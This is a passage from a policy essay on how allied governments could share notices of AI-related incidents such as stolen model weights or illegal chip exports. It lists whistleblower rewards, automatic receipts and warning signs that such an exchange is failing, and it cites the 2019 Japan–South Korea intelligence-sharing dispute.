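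Insiders may notice things that no instrument can detect. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to start investigating a credible report within 60 days. An agreement between allies could extend the bill's protection to people who report to other governments, such as an engineer in Osaka who reports to Japanese officials.

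### Checking the governments

Checking whether a government passes on what it learns is harder, but automatic receipts would help. When the developer reported that its weights had been stolen, the American filing system could send Japan only a reference number and the date. If no notice followed within 72 hours, Japan would know to ask for one. An independent auditor in each country could also compare the reports received with the notices sent.

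Governments should agree in advance on the signs that the arrangement is failing, since each has an innocent explanation and officials will be reluctant to accuse an ally. The most useful are:

- **Late notices.** One delay may mean that an official was ill. If half of all notices miss the deadline, the approval process is too slow or somebody is using it to hold information back.
- **Empty reports.** A notice should let the recipient do something, such as block an account or question a buyer. If recipients rarely act on notices, either the reports contain too little or they are going to the wrong office.
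- **Routine refusals.** Officials may withhold a detail for 30 days for good reason. If they renew most refusals, the exception has replaced the duty.
- **News arriving first.** Allies may learn of an incident from a newspaper before they receive a notice, as some EU governments seem to have done with the encryption weaknesses in December.
- **One-way traffic.** A country with more AI companies will naturally send more notices. It is a bad sign if a country with a large industry sends almost none.
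- **Silence.** A year without reports could mean a year without thefts. Governments can test this by sending a fictional report through the system without warning and timing how long it takes to reach the other side.
- **Information turning up in trade disputes.** A ministry might quote a chip count in a subsidy complaint that it could only have got from a notice, or a local company might learn a rival's customer list.

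The last of these would most discourage companies from being candid. If the recipient misuses one kind of information, such as chip counts, the country that sent it should be able to stop sharing that kind while continuing to warn about thefts. Without that option, a dispute can threaten the whole exchange. In August 2019, weeks after Japan tightened controls on chemicals for South Korean chipmakers, South Korea announced that it would end the two countries' agreement to share military intelligence. It suspended that decision in November, hours before the agreement would have expired.
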